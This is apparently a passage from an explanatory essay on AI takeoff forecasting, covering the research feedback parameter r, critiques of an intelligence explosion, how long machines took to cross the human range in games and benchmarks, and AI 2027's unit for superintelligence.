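When *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes the same amount of time, and no more computer time than the one before. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes more computer time than the last, but progress never stops. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, and with *r* at 2 the model reaches infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so either *r* would fall or something else would run short before then.

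Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that research productivity will fall too quickly for such an acceleration to last. He compares looking for ideas to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He says replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researchers.

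He is right that AI researchers would face the same problem, but a fall in research productivity doesn't by itself show whether AI's efficiency would rise faster than the difficulty of improving it. In his semiconductor example, chip capacity doubled about every two years, which makes roughly a three-million-fold improvement over those 43 years. If research effort rose about eighteenfold to achieve this, *r* was about 5. Chips could not do the research that improved them, but if they had been able to do all of it, their improvement would easily have kept up with the growing difficulty. Drug research might look much worse by the same test.

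Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI made nine-tenths of a research process instantaneous but left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers need big, expensive tests to learn which to keep. Once coding no longer holds them up, writing code faster helps less and less. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a rapid acceleration only if AI's research taste, its ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them, improves faster than good ideas run out.

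Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough yet for progress to sustain its own acceleration. In the data they use, gaining one point on Epoch's Capabilities Index takes about 15% more effective compute. If *r* is 1, getting that 15% from better algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. So each new point would have to make AI useful enough to raise total research effort by at least 15%.

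Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure is no more than about 9% per point. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with the company's model Claude. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the recent Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point because 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive. Even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

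The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If efficiency grew tenfold a year from the same research effort, as Epoch AI's guess would imply, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the reported gain of 9% would already exceed it. If efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, the figure from Gundlach and colleagues, *r* would be below 0.7 and the threshold would be about 23%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they think the contribution of each extra point has been rising.

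Companies are handing more of their research to AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. On Anthropic's index of research automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. If its engineers really are several times as productive, something else, such as the supply of compute for experiments, must be limiting the research.

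In an article for Epoch AI, Ho leans against a runaway acceleration for the same reason: efficiency may be hard to raise quickly without larger training runs. But he gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research. He also notes that better data might get around the shortage of compute. Automated researchers could test thousands of ways to filter text or design practice problems, and many of those tests would need only small models.

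## How fast have machines crossed the human range, and do they slow above it?

Machines now beat the best people at many tasks, so we can also judge how wide the human range is by how long machines took to go from beating weak performers to beating strong ones. If an ordinary person and Einstein are very close in intelligence, as on Yudkowsky's scale, a program that can beat beginners should soon beat champions.

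Machines took decades to cross the human range in the best-known games. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 40 years to go from a rating of 1300, a little below the average player, to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about 40 years to go from respectable amateur to world class.

### What a gap in ratings means

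Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the formula behind chess ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect to score half a point per game. A lead of 400 rating points gives odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 multiplies the odds by ten. For the 1,500 rating points between 1300 and 2800, the odds are 10^(1,500/400), or about 5,600 to 1, so the stronger program should score about 5,600 game points for every one its opponent scores.

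Nobody has checked this with a match of thousands of games. The two ratings are connected through chains of opponents rated in between, which works only if someone who beats the players that beat you will also beat you. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where that assumption fails and Elo ratings mean nothing. Ratings are also relative. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's would change no prediction, so Elo can't show that one player is twice as good as another. Unlike an IQ gap, though, an Elo gap does predict how often each player will win.

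### How good are the histories?

The 40-year figure for chess comes from a graph drawn before 1993, so its last years were a guess, which turned out to be about right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts earlier and gives 49 years. A program from 1957 supposedly played at about 800, a beginner's level, but AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of that rating. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although one short match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, 20 points above the highest rating any person has had.

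*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years, because programs could probably beat beginners by 1987. That start date rests on informed guesses, since early programs seldom entered human tournaments. The end date is better established. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and by October a newer version could win 89 out of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 363 Elo points. To be stronger than the newer version, Ke Jie would have had to win more than 89% of his games against the May version.

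AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in checkers, from 1956 to 1994, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. The data come mostly from Wikipedia, where the researchers found several discrepancies. The program Chinook became champion without ever defeating Marion Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had pancreatic cancer.

Machines also took about two decades to cross the human range in other games. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives that figure for backgammon. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years for StarCraft, a strategy video game, ending when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional. AlphaStar could issue commands faster than people can, and it would compare less well with them without that advantage.

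Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person in 2015. The untrained baseline was the median score of five people, 81%. The trained baseline was one annotator who had learned many of the categories and made 5.1% errors, against 4.5% for the program. People don't compete at sorting photographs, so programs might have taken longer to pass a true champion.

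### Why did it take so long?

Scott Alexander believed Yudkowsky's diagram until he saw these histories. On Slate Star Codex, he considered two more explanations besides harmful mutations and a human range that really is enormous.

One is that brains evolved for tasks other than chess or arithmetic. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few sums a second on a machine capable of billions. Someone who catches a ball easily but can't multiply 37 by 46 may be in a similar position. If so, a weak chess player uses very little of the brain's power and a grandmaster uses much more, which would make the human range wide in chess and narrow in the things brains evolved to do.

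Alexander thought driving seemed to refute this, since it depends on seeing and moving. In 2017, progress on self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the level of the worst and the best human drivers. Waymo now runs driverless taxis and reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, but reaching that level took many years.

Alexander's other explanation is that a task consists of many abilities, and a machine can be far above us at some and far below us at others. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and a machine crosses the human range in one after another, taking three years for each. It then takes 30 years to cross the human range at the whole job. Alexander thought this explanation was partly true but was surprised that the mixture of abilities so often averaged out within the human range. A commenter replied that people only hold contests when both sides have a chance;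 nobody stages one between a person and a computer at filling in spreadsheets, for example.

Another commenter pointed out that old chess programs looked ahead through possible moves and replies, so each extra move multiplied the work. With ten options at every turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A computer that doubles in speed every two years can therefore look one move further ahead about every seven years. On this account, the slow climb reflects the pace of hardware improvement as much as the differences in skill between people.

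### The distance in compute

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' compute grew only 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 1,500 points takes 6.2 orders of magnitude. If compute grows 38% a year, that takes 44 years, close to the 40 that AI Impacts found. It would take about ten years at the growth rate of the largest AI training runs, which is about fourfold a year, and about six if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. So crossing the human range, which took about 40 years in chess, could take a few years today, even if the range is just as wide.

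The 6.2 orders of magnitude don't reflect hardware alone. Thompson and colleagues find that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess performance, but programmers improved their methods over the same decades, so a fitted line can attribute the gains from both to compute. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and attributes only 30% to 50% of recent progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms.

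Keeping the program unchanged isolates the effect of compute. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* matched Stockfish 8 against copies of itself with half the thinking time, and repeated the halving down to very low speeds. Its measurements divide into three steps of equal size in compute.

| Rating at the start | Rating after 16 times the compute | Points gained | Odds against its slower self |
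|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 2802 | 899 | about 177 to 1 |
| 2802 | 3205 | 403 | about 10 to 1 |
| 3205 | 3302 | 97 | about 1.7 to 1 |

With Stockfish 8, going from a good amateur's level to a world champion's takes only 16 times the compute. The next 500 rating points take 256 times as much. Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, but the programs people actually ran on home computers didn't reach that level until around 2005 or 2006. For those last years, at least, home computers were fast enough and lacked only a better program.

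The table is also the clearest evidence of diminishing returns above the human level, though it comes from one engine playing itself. Another engine, Houdini 3, was still getting much stronger at speeds where Stockfish 8's gains had begun to shrink. Developers also test their changes mostly in very fast games, so they may not have tuned the program for long thinking times.

The amount of compute that separates a beginner from a champion therefore depends on the algorithm. Grace wrote in 2015 that chess programs gained 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, so gaining 1,500 points would take 25 to 50 doublings. She guessed that human brains gain much more per doubling in size. A doubling is about seven standard deviations of human brain size on a logarithmic scale. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence is one-third, that corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of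 intelligence. If intelligence accounts for about half of the differences in chess skill, the gain is around 300 points per doubling, and 1,500 points would take five doublings. With the newer correlation of 0.24 from Pietschnig and colleagues, it would take about six.

Grace called each of these steps problematic, and differences between people are a poor guide to what a larger brain could do. The comparison still gives a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than game programs did, but she saw no reason to expect a general method to improve faster than a narrow one.

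### Crossings in months

Machines have recently crossed the human range very quickly on some tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95% for GPT-6 Astra. The average test-taker gets 60%, but at least two people solved each puzzle, so a group of people can reach 100%.

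Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). During that time, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors and every faulty problem had counted as a failure, the first score should have been about 9%, so the correction explains little of the rise. The larger problem is that there is no good human baseline, because specialists wrote the problems to take other specialists days or weeks, and hardly anyone could attempt problems from every field.

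Competitive programming allows a closer comparison with chess, because the contest site Codeforces rates its members using a similar formula for the odds that one will beat another. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives GPT-4o a rating of about 800, better than 11% of competitors, and o3 about 2,700, better than 99.8%. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced o3 that December. Chess programs took more than four decades to gain as many points. However, the two scales cover different groups of players, and the best human programmers were still far above o3.

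In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but it took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, though a few contestants scored higher.

More compute for text prediction can't explain jumps this quick. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple model in which a correct answer needs *T* tokens in a row to be right. If *L* is the reducible loss, the share of correct answers is

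accuracy = e^(−*LT*)

To go from 3% to 95%, *L* has to fall by a factor of ln(0.03)/ln(0.95), or about 68, which is roughly six halvings. They estimate that each halving takes about 90 times the compute, so six take around a trillion times. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 took 16 months, in which effective compute would have grown about twentyfold at Genewein and colleagues' rate. The model is crude because it treats every token as an independent risk, but that can hardly explain a gap of ten orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and practice on similar puzzles must account for most of the rise. A company can use all three to improve its score on a particular test, so fast progress on a benchmark may overstate progress on work that no benchmark covers.

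Machines are still well inside the human range, or below it, at other tasks. AI Impacts quotes an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that 20 years of research had taken robotic grasping less than 1% of the way to the human level. That estimate is about a decade old and robots have improved since, but most people are still much better at handling objects they haven't seen before. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure a gap, though they fit Alexander's picture of a job whose parts cross the human range at different times.

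In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. He added that the stretch so far had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He did not withdraw his claim that there is a lot of room above Einstein. Language models may be a special case. They learn from human writing, which brings them to an ordinary human level quickly, but there is much less writing by geniuses.

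### The human range as a unit

Some forecasters use the human range to measure what lies beyond it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the calculations behind the later stages of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that matches the best human researcher but works 30 times faster and in many copies. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher at the AI company and the best one.

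They measure the gap in ratios. If the best researcher's work is worth six times the median researcher's, a superintelligent researcher's work is worth 6 × 6 = 36 times the best researcher's.

They use the same unit to estimate a date. They assume that reaching the level of the median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that reaching the level of the best takes 5 more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next stage covers a gap twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², or 2.25. That brings the total from 15 years to about 34, adding 19 years of human work. If going from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the next stage would take 60. They forecast that AI will do this research, 25 times faster than people at the start of the stage and 250 times faster at the end, which would shorten the 19 years to about four months. Their 80% range for that stage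 is two weeks to 56 years.

This calculation assumes that researchers' skill follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. It also assumes that each doubling of total research multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same factor, both within the human range and above it, and that there is plenty of room above the best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that at the limits of intelligence, better choice of experiments alone could make research at least 1,000 times more productive than the best humans can, because they see no sharp fall in returns at the top of the human range and no reason to believe that humans are near the limit. Their evidence on the gap between the best and median researchers is a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone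 were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. They say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

The unit also changes with the size of the company. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A company that grew from 100 people to 10,000 would therefore raise the bar for superintelligence by more than half, even if the machines stayed the same. As Grace argued, the spread between people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer the next improvement.

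Chess allows a rough test of the standard for superintelligence in *AI 2027*, which is to exceed the best human by twice the gap between professionals and the best human. Professional players start at a rating of about 2200, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. The gap is 682 points, which puts the threshold at about 4250. In July 2020, 14 years after programs had passed every human, the best program was rated 3558, about halfway from the best human to the threshold. By this standard, no chess program was yet superintelligent, although no human had any realistic chance against the best ones. The revised model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 expects full automation of coding several years later than *AI 2027* did, but it still uses this gap as its unit.

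### Above the champions

Progress in chess did not slow when programs passed the human range. The best program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020 on the Swedish list. The early ratings are doubtful and the human and computer lists don't match exactly, but there is no sign of a barrier at the human level. The Stockfish experiment suggests that each extra point took more compute, but faster hardware and better programs made up for it.

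AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance, but checkers has one. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position, so nobody can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. A program could still get better at setting traps for weak opponents. In Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, a program already plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so researchers can measure how far any other player is from perfect play on those boards.

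A score can reach its maximum while the ability it measures keeps improving. Thompson and colleagues found that BP's success rate in drilling for oil rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing. That can't happen three times in a row, because the gains would total 129 points and a success rate can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any score with a maximum, a developer whose compute grows slowly eventually closes the gap with one whose compute grows quickly. On a scale with no maximum, such as Elo, the gap may never close. If a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in effective compute held indefinitely, a company whose effective compute grew tenfold a year would gain about 84 more points each year than one whose effective compute grew 4.5-fold.

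In their example, a programmer who wants each few hours of work to be correct will soon find little difference between the best model and a cheaper one, while a programmer who wants to hand over longer and longer projects will keep noticing the difference.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in another way, because small errors in what we know about the present grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose an error in the measured state of the atmosphere doubles every two days. Making the measurements twice as accurate then extends useful forecasts by two days, and making them a thousand times as accurate extends them by about 20. Thompson and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in computing makes three-day temperature forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree. Such gains are worth a lot of money, but no amount of intelligence will let us predict next summer's weather day by day.

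### Does brilliance bring results?

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued more broadly in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that individual brilliance brings limited results. Many people with exceptional IQs lead ordinary lives, he wrote, and what the successful ones achieve depends on their circumstances and on the tools and knowledge that civilisation gives them. He concluded that a single superhuman brain would run into the same limits.

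Like Kelly's, this argument is about benefit rather than performance. The long study of gifted children that Hsu describes is also evidence against it. Many brilliant people achieve little, but on average people with more ability achieved more, even within the top 1%. A machine also wouldn't have to work as an isolated genius, since a company can run thousands of copies and give every copy the knowledge in its libraries.

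The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that chess is unusual, and that in many real tasks people are already close to the best possible performance because the remaining error comes from unpredictability in the world. For example, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

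A simpler version of the prediction, that trained persuaders are close to the limit of persuasion, has evidently failed already. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

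The evidence doesn't quite refute the exact prediction, because changing someone's mind about a policy doesn't make them act against their interests. Donating does cost people money, but they may be glad they gave, and a charity appeal is quite different from talking a stranger out of their savings. A direct test would require getting people to do something they would regret, which would be unethical at high stakes.

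Forecasting error has a minimum that we can calculate. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If the best available evidence makes an event 70% likely, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Large differences in judgement can therefore produce small differences in score, so it is hard for any forecaster to score far better than the others.

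The results so far don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, still led the best language model on its test, ForecastBench, scoring about 0.08 against 0.10 (lower is better). Extending the trend, it projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The test's questions cover much more than geopolitics, and models have improved a good deal in the past year. Even if models catch up, the prediction would not be refuted unless they clearly beat a trained team with its own tools, and nobody knows how much more accurate forecasts on such questions can get.
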